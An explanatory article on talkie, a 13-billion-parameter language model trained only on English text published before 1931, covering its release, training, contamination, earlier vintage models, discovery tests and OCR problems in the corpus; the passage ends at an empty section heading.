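# talkie: a language model trained only on texts published before 1931

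## What talkie is

talkie is a large language model whose training text stops at the end of 1930. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford announced it on 27 April 2026 in *Introducing talkie* (2026). It has 13 billion parameters, and its makers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The name, which they write in lower case, is the old slang for films with sound, still something of a novelty in 1930.

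The announcement uses the term "vintage" language model, taken from the AI researcher Owain Evans, for a model trained only on text from before a chosen past date. Other writers call these "historical" or "history" language models. Earlier vintage models existed, but Levine and colleagues knew of none as large as talkie.

### The release

The talkie model came out on Monday 27 April. Duvenaud's Twitter announcement, reproduced in Frank Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* (Futurism, 2026), carries that date. The historian Benjamin Breen, who had tried the model for some months beforehand, also wrote in Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* that it came out "on Monday". Some accounts wrongly give 28 April, the day the first write-ups appeared.

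The talkie project released three models, which are free to download from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The code to run them is on GitHub. The first model, talkie-1930-13b-base, only continues text, for example by finishing a half-written sentence. The second, talkie-1930-13b-it, is the same model after further training to answer requests and hold a conversation, and it is also available on a public chat page. The third, talkie-web-13b-base, is a "modern twin" with the same design but trained on recent web pages, so that researchers can compare talkie with it. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the project's site also runs a live feed in which Claude Sonnet, a model made by Anthropic, sends talkie questions around the clock.

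Both of the 1930 models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, alter and redistribute them, including for profit. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted the licence the next day in a post also titled *Introducing talkie*. He lists the file sizes as 53.1 gigabytes for the base model and 26.6 for the conversational one. Both models have the same number of parameters, and the difference in size is consistent with storing roughly four bytes per parameter in the base model's file and two in the other.

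The team released the models without the training text. Willison hoped the team would include it, since all of it is out of copyright, and Levine wrote on Twitter that the team would do its best to share the data "or at least scripts to reproduce it". In May 2026 talkie's Hugging Face page still listed no public dataset. Without the corpus, an outsider who suspects that a page from 1950 slipped into the training text can't search for it and has to look for traces in what the model writes.

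### The authors and their funders

Radford is the best known of the three authors. He was lead author of the 2018 OpenAI paper that introduced GPT, the line of models behind ChatGPT, and later worked on the speech recogniser Whisper and the image generator DALL-E. The Decoder reports that he left OpenAI in December 2024 and became an adviser to the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in March 2025. Duvenaud is an associate professor of computer science and statistics at the University of Toronto. Levine, an AI researcher, has answered users' questions on the project's Hugging Face page.

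Press accounts differ on who led the project. Malwarebytes' *Researchers built a chatbot that only knows the world before 1931* (2026) describes Duvenaud as leading the work with two collaborators. Nick Bild, in *This Chatbot Is Frozen in 1930*, credits a team led by Levine, and IO+'s *Want to talk to someone from 1930* describes all three as leaders. The announcement lists Levine first and names no leader. Nothing in it supports calling talkie Radford's project, despite his fame.

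The project is non-profit. Its acknowledgements thank Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and Anthropic for "support with funding and compute", without specifying what each provided. IO+ reports that Anthropic's contribution included compute, meaning time on the specialised chips needed for training.

### How a model like this comes about

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each of which is a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark. The model is a large calculation that takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. talkie has 13 billion parameters, which makes it small compared with the models behind today's commercial chatbots.

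Pretraining sets the model's parameters. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its predicted probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across the whole corpus. The model learns whatever helps it predict the next token, and much of that is knowledge of the world the text describes, so it can learn about railways or Herbert Hoover without anyone entering those facts directly.

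This stage produces the base model, which does not converse well because it treats a question as text to continue, and a plausible continuation may be another question. Instruction tuning produces the conversational version by training the base model further on many examples of requests with suitable replies. Talkie's developers took these examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar old reference works, then used two of Anthropic's present-day Claude models to improve the results.

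That last step makes the 1930 chat model less strictly vintage than the base model. Modern material reached the base model only through errors in its corpus, while modern software also graded the chat model's answers and chatted with it. Willison, who has long wanted models built purely from licensed or out-of-copyright data, thinks the base model qualifies but the chat model doesn't quite. It therefore helps to know which of the two someone used when they report what "talkie" did.

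The modern twin got no conversational training in this release, so its counterpart is talkie's base model. According to the notes in talkie's Hugging Face collection, the two models have the same architecture, or layout of calculations, and were trained with the same number of FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and the total is the usual measure of the computation used in training. Any difference between the two models should therefore come from their training text. The twin's text comes from FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages, and differs from talkie's in subject matter and cleanliness as well as date, so any of these could be the cause.

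### Why the text stops in 1930

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which no text should be in its training data. For talkie, that date is 31 December 1930, chosen for legal reasons. In the United States, copyright in works of that age lasts until the end of the 95th year after publication, so works published in 1930 became free for anyone to use on 1 January 2026, about four months before talkie's release. Gizmodo's *Talkie Is a 'Vintage LLM' Trained on Pre-1930 Data to Help Facilitate 'Time Travel'* points out that this lets the project avoid the copyright question raised by other language models.

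talkie's developers chose the latest cutoff the law allowed, not a date just before some discovery they wanted to test for. The same rule would let them add another year of text every January. Several accounts, including Duvenaud's Twitter post, call the data "pre-1930", but it includes texts from 1930.

The cutoff marks the latest date that talkie's training text should have, but much of that text is decades older. Breen warns that the model is not reliably grounded in 1930 and describes it as a free-floating index of ideas from across the 19th and early 20th centuries.

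### What the authors wanted it for

Levine and colleagues give two purposes. The first is conversation with the past, or a simulation of it. They ask what a reader would say to someone with no knowledge of the modern world, and what that person would ask in return. A modern chatbot can imitate a voice from 1930, but its training data covers the Second World War, so it can only role-play not knowing about it. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using such models to study the human mind, treats talking to a vintage model as a different kind of exchange because the limit comes from the model's training. Duvenaud has suggested a more practical use, which is to examine how people might have understood a law or an event with only the knowledge of their own time, according to Malwarebytes, which cites an interview with The Register.

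The second purpose is to research how language models generalise, meaning how they cope with things unlike anything in their training text. One proposal is to measure how well a vintage model anticipates events after its cutoff. Another is to test whether one could arrive at later inventions by itself. Three suggested examples are Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent on xerography, the process behind the photocopier. A related question, from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is whether a model trained up to 1911 could discover general relativity as Einstein did in 1915. Testing this would require a model with an earlier cutoff than talkie's, because talkie's corpus runs fifteen years past Einstein's result.

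They also propose testing whether a model trained on no text about digital computers can learn to write programs from a few examples. All of these proposals reflect a broader worry that researchers may have mistaken some effects of training on web text for facts about language models in general. Nearly every language model studied has learned from the web, either directly or by training on the output of models that did. A model trained on other text gives researchers a way to check.

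### Contamination

These experiments appeal to researchers partly because of contamination, which is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve 50 of the 100 problems on a test and has seen the answers to 20 of the others on the web. It scores 70, the same as a model that can solve 70 without having seen any answers. Developers can search their training data for the exact wording of a test and delete it, but the search easily misses paraphrases, translations and forum threads that discuss the questions.

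A 1930 cutoff removes most of this contamination. HumanEval, the set of Python programming problems that Levine and colleagues use, dates from 2021, so no text published before 1931 could contain its answers. They therefore call vintage models "contamination-free by construction".

Text or facts from after the cutoff can enter the training data by mistake, for instance when a library catalogue gives a modern book the wrong date. This is usually called temporal leakage, though some press coverage, including Gizmodo's, also calls it contamination. talkie's developers acknowledge that the model has some leakage, including details of the Second World War and the United Nations. The harm depends on the test. A stray page about the United Nations wouldn't teach the model Python, so the programming results are fairly safe, but it could spoil a test of whether the model can foresee the 1940s.

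The phrase also covers only tests whose text was written after 1930. If someone builds a quiz from passages of Dickens, talkie's training data may well include them.

### Bits per byte

The talkie paper tests whether a model anticipates an event by calculating how surprising a sentence describing that event is to the model, in bits per byte. Asking the model directly would be less informative, because a base model doesn't reliably answer questions, and a single reply shows little about the probabilities it assigned to the alternatives.

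The idea of measuring surprise in bits comes from data compression. Nathan Barry (2026) explains in *Can gzip be a language model?* that if a model gives a symbol, such as a token, the probability $p$, an ideal code based on that model needs $-\log_2 p$ bits to store it. A token with probability one half needs 1 bit, and one with probability 1 in 1,024 needs 10. Less likely text needs more bits, so the number of bits works as a measure of surprise.

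For a whole sentence, one adds up the costs of its tokens, each judged in the light of the tokens before it. Training software normally does this sum with natural logarithms, which gives the total negative log-likelihood in units called nats. Dividing by $\ln 2$ (about 0.693) turns nats into bits, and dividing by the length of the text in bytes makes long and short sentences comparable:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{total negative log-likelihood in nats}}{\ln 2 \times \text{number of bytes}}$$

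Suppose the model assigns a probability of $2^{-140}$ to a sentence of 100 bytes, which in plain English text means 100 letters, spaces and punctuation marks. The probability is tiny because so many other sentences are possible. The negative log-likelihood is $140 \times 0.693$, or about 97 nats. Dividing that by $0.693 \times 100$ gives a score of 1.4 bits per byte.

A small difference in score can mean a large difference in probability. Suppose another sentence of the same length scores 1.6. The difference adds up to 20 bits over the whole sentence, and $2^{20}$ is a little over a million, so the model assigns the second sentence about a millionth of the probability of the first.

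Averaging per byte also makes it possible to compare models that split text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions, so an average per token would be misleading, but the number of bytes in a sentence is the same for every model. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses this measure to compare talkie with other historical models, the smallest of which has 340 million parameters.

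The measure is limited as a test of forecasting because it registers every kind of surprise. A sentence can score high because the event would have astonished a reader in 1930, because it contains an unfamiliar surname, or just because it is written in the clipped style of a modern newspaper. A single score doesn't show which reason applies, so any claim that a model did or didn't predict an event has to rest on comparisons between sentences that differ only in their date.

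## Models trained on the past before talkie

Researchers in economics and history wanted models like talkie before anyone called such models "vintage". The economists needed a model whose training text didn't mention later share prices or elections, so that they could test its forecasts fairly. The historians wanted one that could write in the voice of an earlier period without adding modern ideas.

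### Lookahead bias

Analysts often check a forecasting method by running it on old data. They might give a language model a company's statements from 2019, ask what could hurt the company in 2020, and compare the answer with what happened. But a model built in 2023 has been trained on a lot of text about 2020, so a good answer may come from its training data rather than from skill at forecasting. Economists call this lookahead bias. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (Sarkar and Vafa, 2024) defines it formally and presents a way to detect it.

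They start by splitting an outcome into a part that someone could have forecast and a part that nobody could:

$$Y_{t+1} = \mu(X_t; I) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here $X_t$ is the text a researcher has at time $t$, $I$ is all the information available by then, and $\mu$ is the best forecast that can be made from both. The remainder, $\varepsilon_{t+1}$, can't be predicted from either. If a model's forecast $\hat\mu$ is correlated with it, so that $\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\mu, \varepsilon_{t+1}) \neq 0$, the model must be using information from after time $t$.

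Asking a model to predict something unpredictable can reveal whether it is using knowledge of later events. Sarkar and Vafa gave a model transcripts of earnings calls, in which companies discuss their results with investors, from September to November 2019 and asked it what risks each firm faced in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although it didn't exist until February 2020. They also gave a model the biographies of candidates in US House races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, whose outcomes economists commonly treat as random. It picked the winner 70–80% of the time.

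Telling the model to ignore later information did not stop the leaks. Deleting company names didn't work either, since a model could still identify the firm from the rest of the text in 70% of cases. Sarkar and Vafa therefore recommend models whose training text ends before the period under study. They add that nobody should have selected that text with hindsight. An archive that keeps news only about firms that survived contains information about the future, even if every article in it is old.

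Sarkar already had a model family of this kind, *StoriesLM*, trained on American newspapers. The first model was trained on articles from 1900, and each later one is the previous year's model trained further on the next year's news, up to 1963. Researchers therefore have a model for every year without training each one from scratch.

Other finance researchers built "chronologically consistent" models for more recent years, where dated text is plentiful. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* describes models of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text, with a separate version for each month from 2013 to 2024. They come close to ordinary models of similar size on common tests, though a gap remains on several. *DatedGPT* (2026) reports a more direct check, in which each model rated 61,290 stock news headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share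 price. A one-standard-deviation rise in the rating from a DatedGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. The figure for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger model with no such cutoff, was 0.295, so the cutoff made little difference on this task. But these models were trained on web pages, whereas a model of 1900 can be trained only on text that survives on paper.

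### Imitating 1914

Historians wouldn't need to train their own models if a modern chatbot could write convincingly as if it were 1914. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) therefore tried cheaper options first. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, giving it the date and telling it to match the style. For comparison, they trained their own small model, GPT-1914, with 774 million parameters, on 26.5 billion tokens from books published between 1880 and 1914. The training took 90 hours on eight specialised chips and would have cost about $1,440 at commercial rates.

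People are not very good at dating short passages, so the team used a third model, which they had trained on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to estimate publication dates. Its estimates for GPT-1914's continuations peaked in the early twentieth century, as they did for the real books, while those for GPT-4o peaked in the twenty-first. The team measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they separate. The divergence from the real books was 0.006 for GPT-1914 and 0.310 for GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o twenty sample passages instead of one did not reduce its divergence (0.350).

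Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, did much better. After training on roughly 2,000 examples of period prose, the smaller GPT-4o-mini came within 0.002 of the real books, slightly closer than GPT-1914. However, the judge only estimated dates, probably from coarse features of style, so it could easily pass a paragraph in perfect Edwardian prose that contained a fact from 1950.

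Underwood and colleagues ran a harder test with human readers. They picked 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time. For example, Alsace belonged to Germany, and doctors often blamed beriberi, a vitamin deficiency, on a fungus. A writer in 1913 imagined a richly coloured sunrise on the moon because nobody had yet seen photographs of a world without an atmosphere. The team wrote a question to fit each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, and tested it only on questions it had not trained on.

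Their first attempt, asking experts whether an answer was plausible for 1914, worked poorly. The experts agreed only moderately, often had to look things up, and had trouble deciding how ethnocentric an answer should be. So the team switched to what they call an intruder test. New experts saw four unlabelled answers to each question, one from a period book and three from models, and had to pick the one from the book. They chose correctly 83 times out of 149, or 56%. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, GPT-4o's 10% and the ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%.

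Readers would pick a perfect imitation as often as the original, so the fine-tuned model was good but still recognisable. Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of the past may require pretraining on period text. The intruder test supports this only indirectly, since it showed that the alternatives fall short but did not include GPT-1914. GPT-1914 might well have fallen short too, because its prose kept to the period but was less coherent than a modern model's.

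They also point out a problem that more training text can't solve. Nobody in 1914 left a record of a conversation with someone from the twenty-first century, so anyone who wants a historical model to chat has to invent one, which introduces some of the present.

### Owain Evans's talk

Evans named these models in a short talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, which treats 2024 as the present and discusses cutoffs from 200 AD to 2019.

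Evans's first proposal is close to what the economists wanted. Developers who build forecasting systems on top of language models could test them on a model with a 2019 cutoff and see how well it forecasts the years to 2024. Evans doesn't expect such a model to foresee the pandemic without any evidence of it. The more interesting test is to give the model the evidence as it accumulated and ask it to forecast the next six months, which human forecasters often got wrong.

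The same method could test invention, for example by checking whether a model with a 1989 cutoff can come up with the web, quantum computing or behavioural economics. A cutoff of 1600 would allow the same test with Newton's laws and probability theory. Evans notes that these older ideas may be simpler than recent ones but still very hard to reach from what people knew at the time.

The humanistic uses begin with "time travel", meaning conversation with someone from 1700. Gizmodo treats the phrase as typical AI hyperbole, but Evans warns that some groups left far more writing than others, which would skew whom the model could imitate. Other ideas in the talk are easier to turn into experiments. One is to measure how surprising special relativity or Shakespeare's plays are to a model trained on text that stops just before them. Another is to train a model on ancient Western and Chinese texts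 together, a combination that no scholar of the time had read, and compare it with a model trained on only one of the two.

Most of the obstacles involve data. Evans suggests a model might need 50 trillion words, and talkie's 260 billion tokens are less than half of one percent of that. Much of the practical engineering knowledge of 1800 was never written down. But Evans thinks the lack of social media posts may not matter much for science and forecasting, and that much of the best material from 1900, such as papers and encyclopedias, survives.

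Evans proposes enlarging a small corpus by having a language model paraphrase real documents. Because a modern model could introduce modern facts, Evans suggests training a weak model on clean text from before 1900, having it write the paraphrases, and then training a better model on the enlarged collection. A state-of-the-art model could cost more than $200 million. To limit the cost, Evans suggests training up to one date, saving a copy, and continuing with later text, much as StoriesLM was trained year by year.

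Evans does not think anyone can remove leakage entirely. Even a perfectly dated archive has "a shadow of the future" on it, Evans writes, because people keep the documents that later turn out to matter. If a library has kept everything by Darwin and little by his forgotten rivals, a model trained on its collection gets a hint about who was right. The economists warn about the same problem of hindsight.

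### The first vintage chatbots

Hobbyists and small teams built most of the earlier models trained on texts from the past, and they generally wanted something they could talk to or play with.

Hayk Grigorian, a college student, trained TimeCapsuleLLM from scratch on over 7,000 books, legal documents and newspapers published in London between 1800 and 1875. *College student's "time travel" AI experiment accidentally outputs real 1834 history* quotes him as saying that the modern information in an existing model like GPT-2 "won't go away" with fine-tuning. An early version used only 5 to 6 gigabytes of text, or over a billion tokens at roughly four bytes per token. It became known for producing a passage about a protest in 1834 that turned out to be real. This is a good result for so small a model, but a limited one, because the model linked a date to an event it could have learned about from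 the London newspapers in its training text. Grigorian was unsure whether more data would ever lead to reasoning.

Grigorian later assembled a 90-gigabyte collection. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026), by another hobbyist, describes training a small model on clean books first and then on the TimeCapsule data. The model got steadily worse once it reached the TimeCapsule data, which was full of broken words and sentences from faulty scanning.

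Trip Venturella's Mr. Chatterbox was trained only on Victorian texts. According to Belshaw's *A Victorian-era LLM*, the training data was more than 28,000 British texts from 1837 to 1899, taken from a British Library dataset. They came to 2.93 billion training tokens. Users can ask about the Crystal Palace or Darwin's theories and get a reply in a Victorian style. Willison (2026) tried the model in March and called it "a promising start", but was still hoping for a useful model trained only on public domain text.

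Ranke-4B, which shares its name with the 19th-century German historian Leopold von Ranke, is a more scholarly effort. According to the project summary in *History LLMs*, it has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens of newspapers, books, letters and government documents, with a cutoff of 1913. The model has no information about the First World War or computing, and it writes in the idiom of its sources. *Chronologic* (2026), a later benchmark for such models, quotes its makers, Göttlich and colleagues, as hoping for "capable research assistants" whose knowledge would match the period, but cautions that compressing millions of documents into one model may smooth out the differences between them. The model might then write like a general average of 1913 rather than like a Prussian official or a Lancashire weaver.

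Michael Hla's GPT-1900, the model of a project called Machina Mirabilis, has 3.29 billion parameters and was trained on 22 billion tokens. Despite its name, the standard model "includes some post-1900 data", as Hla notes in *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the description of a later version. That matters because Hla wanted GPT-1900 to discover twentieth-century physics. He also trained a separate line of models without the post-1900 data.

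### The general relativity test

Hassabis proposed his 1911 test at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He sees it as a test of general AI, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar idea for known scientific breakthroughs in general.

By the 1911 cutoff, a good part of the work leading to general relativity had already been done. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and, in 1907, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. In a popular thought experiment that illustrates this idea, a person in a closed elevator can't tell whether the floor presses on their feet because the elevator is standing on Earth or because a rocket is accelerating it through empty space. Einstein still had to turn this idea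 into a theory in which matter curves space and time, which he completed in 1915.

GPT-1900 had more physics to discover, since its text was meant to stop before quantum theory and special relativity as well. Hla trained the base model further on old physics texts, then on examples of instructions and answers, and then by reinforcement learning. In this last method, the model produces many answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely. For one resulting version, which Hla describes in *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the task is to work out why 19th-century physics can't explain evidence such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal.

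Hla then tried the model on phenomena of this kind and on the elevator thought experiment. Zhang reports that it produced some striking answers. For the photoelectric effect, it once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it did not develop the idea, and most attempts failed. The model usually produced plausible physical language in the style of its sources, but did not coherently explain how the phenomena fit together.

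Even the good answers are open to the objection that the person running the test can supply the discovery without meaning to. Physicists in 1900 faced a great many unexplained results and did not know which few would overturn the subject. A prompt about the photoelectric effect already identifies one of them. The elevator experiment reveals more, since seeing that gravity and acceleration were connected was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Reinforcement learning can also supply part of the answer, though less visibly. A model trained to explain why classical physics fails starts from a conclusion that most physicists of 1900 would have resisted. In the standard version of GPT-1900, a phrase about pulses of light might also simply come from a page printed after 1900.

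The stricter line of models addresses the last point, at least as far as Hla's filters work. To deal with the hints, Evans had already suggested giving a model more and more help and recording how much it needs before it fills in the rest. A model that needed only a list of odd measurements would be far more impressive than one that needed the elevator as well. Hints also weaken the evidence only when a model succeeds. GPT-1900 mostly failed even with them, which makes its failures more convincing.

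In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that language models of any size will fail to make discoveries like general relativity. He draws on a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to new axioms, followed by deduction from those axioms. Language models are good at induction, or finding patterns in many examples, and increasingly good at deduction. The jump is what philosophers call abduction, which means inventing an explanation that isn't in the data. General relativity is Zahavy's main example because there was so little data to find a pattern in. He thinks a model would also need a simulated physical world to experiment in.

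GPT-1900 is weak evidence for this. It is so small that it would probably struggle with the mathematics of general relativity even if someone gave it the axioms, so its failure can't show that the jump is what it lacks. Zhang also describes a better example, a July 2026 experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues gave a model many simulated planetary systems, all obeying Newton's laws. The model arrived at a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. Yet Mullainathan thinks AI can do more than find patterns. In May 2026 an AI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance because the model introduced small new abstractions, but he doesn't consider it equal to Einstein's leap because the model also drew on ideas already in the mathematical literature. Still, the result is hard to reconcile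 with the view that language models only find patterns and deduce.

### How small these models were

A vintage model's failure at physics or conversation means little if the model was trained on too little text to do either well. Mr. Chatterbox was trained on about one ninetieth as much text as talkie, and GPT-1900 on about a twelfth. Ranke-4B was the closest of the four to talkie in scale, with a little under a third as many training tokens and parameters. TypewriterLM, another model with a 1913 cutoff, appeared in the spring of 2026 and has 7.24 billion parameters.

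The gap is wider in computation, because a larger model does more arithmetic per token. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six FLOPs per parameter per token. One pass through the data would therefore take about $4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs for GPT-1900, $2 \times 10^{21}$ for Ranke-4B and $2 \times 10^{22}$ for talkie. The total for talkie is roughly ten times that for Ranke-4B and nearly fifty times that for GPT-1900.

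Money was part of the reason, but hobbyists also had trouble finding clean, reliably dated text to train on. Constantin threw out every document without a clear date, however good it was. When he tried to date the books in Project Gutenberg, a large free library of old works, he could be completely sure of the year for only 5,300 of them.

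## Gathering and cleaning the pre-1931 text

Hobbyists had already struggled to find clean, reliably dated text, and talkie's developers needed far more of it. Because there was no digital publishing before 1931, the whole corpus had to be transcribed from physical pages. Transcription software can misread a page, and a page can also have been printed later than its catalogue date.

### The collections

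Levine and colleagues credit three existing projects for talkie's mix of books, periodicals, patents and court decisions. The Institutional Data Initiative, based at Harvard Law School's library, turns library holdings into datasets. The Internet Archive is a non-profit digital library to which anyone can upload. Common Pile is a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text for training language models. The team may have used others too, and it has not broken the corpus down by source, type of document or decade.

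Harvard's collection is the best documented of these. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes, containing 242 billion tokens of text, that Google scanned for Harvard Library from 2006 on. Talkie's acknowledgements include both Cargnelutti and Brobston. Only about 44% of the text is English, or roughly 106 billion tokens. Even if talkie's developers used every English page, more than half of the model's 260 billion training tokens must have come from somewhere else, unless they repeated some pages. This estimate is rough because the count depends on how the software splits the text. Five common tokenizers give counts from 248 to 312 billion tokens for Harvard's whole collection.

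Harvard's volumes also give some idea of how talkie's corpus is probably spread across periods. About 61% of them date from 1820 to 1920, and 37% from 1880 to 1910. If the rest of the corpus is at all similar, the 1920s make up a small part of it, which would fit Breen's impression that the model isn't really grounded in 1930. Literature and language make up the largest share of Harvard's volumes, at 24%, followed by law at 13%. Technology accounts for under 2%, so the patents may matter more than the books for experiments on invention.

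The missing breakdown of documents by type limits what anyone can conclude from talkie's behaviour. A model trained mostly on court decisions would differ from one trained mostly on newspapers, even with the same cutoff. If talkie is stiff, pious or good at arithmetic, the cause could be the period or the mix of documents.

The developers kept to "primarily" English text because checking the data requires close familiarity with the documents, and they are native English speakers. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026), which describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and three small models trained on it, gives examples of the familiarity needed. Kocur found the Polish name for "Polish People's Republic", which looks like a sure sign of communist-era text, in political agitation from 1905 to 1907, and found "Stalin" as a surname in the press of 1914. A team without good Polish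 would probably have deleted those documents as modern.

Levine and colleagues call adding other languages a high priority because it would make the corpus larger and widen its range of perspectives. Harvard's collection alone has about 42 billion tokens of German and 34 billion of French. The team estimates that the corpus could grow to well over a trillion tokens.

Outsiders can't check any of this directly because the team released the models without the corpus. At release, talkie's GitHub account had one repository, which held code for running the models but no scripts for rebuilding their training data.

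### How OCR fails on old pages

Conventional optical character recognition finds the lines of type in an image of a page, separates them into characters or words, and identifies the letters largely by their shapes. Companies first developed it for their own paperwork, according to Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026), whose lead author, Chloë Farr, is among the people talkie's developers thank. Unlike an office letter, which has one column of sharp black type on white paper, an old newspaper has six narrow columns, worn type, and ink showing through from the other side.

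Levine and colleagues illustrate the result with a page of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. In the book, the people near the Emerald City wear clothes of a "lovely emerald green color". The machine's version begins `^he people were all dressed in clothing of a l^^ely e^merald ^reen coloi`. The first edition had colour drawings around and behind the text, so the stray marks may be bits of the drawings.

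The errors get worse further down the page. "Everything is green here" becomes `everytliinff is ere`. The software read an *h* as *li* and a *g* as *ff*, and it dropped the word "green". It also dropped "blue was the" from a sentence about the Munchkins' favourite colour. A person can guess most of the misread letters, but can't tell from this page that the Munchkins liked blue.

It is unknown how common such pages are in talkie's corpus. For Harvard's books, Cargnelutti and colleagues report an average OCR quality score of about 88 out of 100 on both Google's own measure and an independent one, but add that the scores are hard to check without going back to the scans. There can also be many bad pages despite a high average. When Kocur corrected a sample of the Polish corpus by hand, 45% of the passages were beyond correction, although the legible ones had only 0.68% of their characters wrong.

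The easiest remedy is to clean the text with regular expressions, or regexes, search patterns that a program applies to a whole corpus. A simple one might delete every caret (^). In the Oz passage, this would turn `e^merald` into "emerald", but it would also turn `^he people` into "he people" and `^reen` into "reen", which are still wrong and now harder to spot. Other typical patterns rejoin words split across lines, or remove page numbers and lines made up mostly of symbols.

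This kind of cleaning can also remove good text. Kocur's pipeline dropped any line of four or more words in which fewer than 55% of the words were alphabetic. That removed about a tenth of the lines but 52% of the digits in the text, because tables and price lists, like garbled text, contain few alphabetic words. Levine and colleagues have not published their own cleaning patterns, so it isn't clear whether talkie's training text lost material such as railway timetables and grain prices in the same way.

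### What the 30% figure means

talkie's developers ran a controlled experiment to find out how much bad OCR matters. They trained language models on different versions of the same pre-1931 texts and compared the results across 63 tests. The model trained on human transcriptions served as the standard, at 100%. The model trained on conventional OCR reached 30%, and regex cleaning brought that up to 68% in the chart, which the text rounds to 70%.

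The announcement's main text describes the 30% as a share of the other model's "performance" for a given amount of compute, while the chart and its caption call it "learning efficiency". The Decoder repeated the first wording. The two terms can mean very different things, and Levine and colleagues don't give a formula.

The 30% figure may refer to the gain over guessing. Suppose the model trained on human transcriptions gets 45% on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing would get 25%. It gains 20 points over guessing, so the OCR model would gain 6 and score 31%. The figure can't refer to the plain score, at least on tests of this type, because 30% of 45 is 13.5%, much worse than guessing.

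Learning efficiency more naturally refers to the amount of training. On this reading, a model trained on OCR text learns as much from 100 units of compute as the other does from 30, so it needs about 3.3 times as much to catch up. This is a smaller handicap than it sounds, because scores usually rise slowly with compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 6 points, then having 30% of the compute costs about 3 points:

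$$6 \times \log_{10}\frac{1}{0.30} \approx 3.1$$

The OCR model would then score about 42%, compared with 31% on the other reading. The efficiency reading seems more likely because it matches the chart's label and avoids the trouble with guessing. On that reading, regex cleaning reduces the extra compute from 3.3 times to about 1.5 times.

If talkie's whole corpus were OCR text cleaned in this way, its 260 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 177 billion tokens of human transcription. That assumes the result holds at talkie's size, which is uncertain. Levine and colleagues don't state how large the experimental models were, how much text they used or how much the results varied between the 63 tests. The experiment is good evidence that bad transcription significantly hurts training and that crude cleaning recovers a surprising amount of the loss, but the exact percentages deserve less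 weight.

### OCR by modern models

The obvious next step is better OCR. A vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts images, can transcribe a scanned page. *Reading the unreadable* (2025), a study of 19th-century English newspapers, found that one such model, Pixtral, far outperformed four purpose-built OCR engines with only light preparation of the images.

These models are good at reading old pages partly because they have learned what text usually looks like. Each word they write depends on both the image and which word would normally come next. The image determines the word when the print is clear, but when it is smudged, the model fills the gap with something plausible based on the modern web text it learned from.

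On another damaged page of the same book, the adjective before Dorothy's shoes might be illegible. The shoes are silver in Baum's text, but a modern model transcribing the page might well write "ruby", because the 1939 film changed them to ruby slippers. A program searching for misspellings or words coined after 1930 wouldn't catch the error. Conventional OCR would have produced obviously garbled text, which is bad for learning English but doesn't teach talkie anything from 1939.

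Levine and colleagues report that the modern systems were more accurate but prone to inserting modern facts into the corpus, "poisoning the exercise". According to Active History, the boom in this type of OCR began because AI companies had run out of fresh web text and turned to printed documents for more training data. An occasional modern fact inserted into an old book does little harm to an ordinary chatbot, since its model has already learned those facts.

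talkie's developers therefore decided to build a "vintage" OCR system of their own and transcribe the whole corpus again. They don't explain how it works. The name suggests a system whose language knowledge also comes from old text, so that its guesses would at least be period guesses. In September 2026 the announcement on their site still described the system as under development, although that wording dates from April and the team may not have revised the page. talkie's Hugging Face page had no OCR model on it at the end of May. The talkie released in April was trained before any such retranscription.

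### How later text gets in

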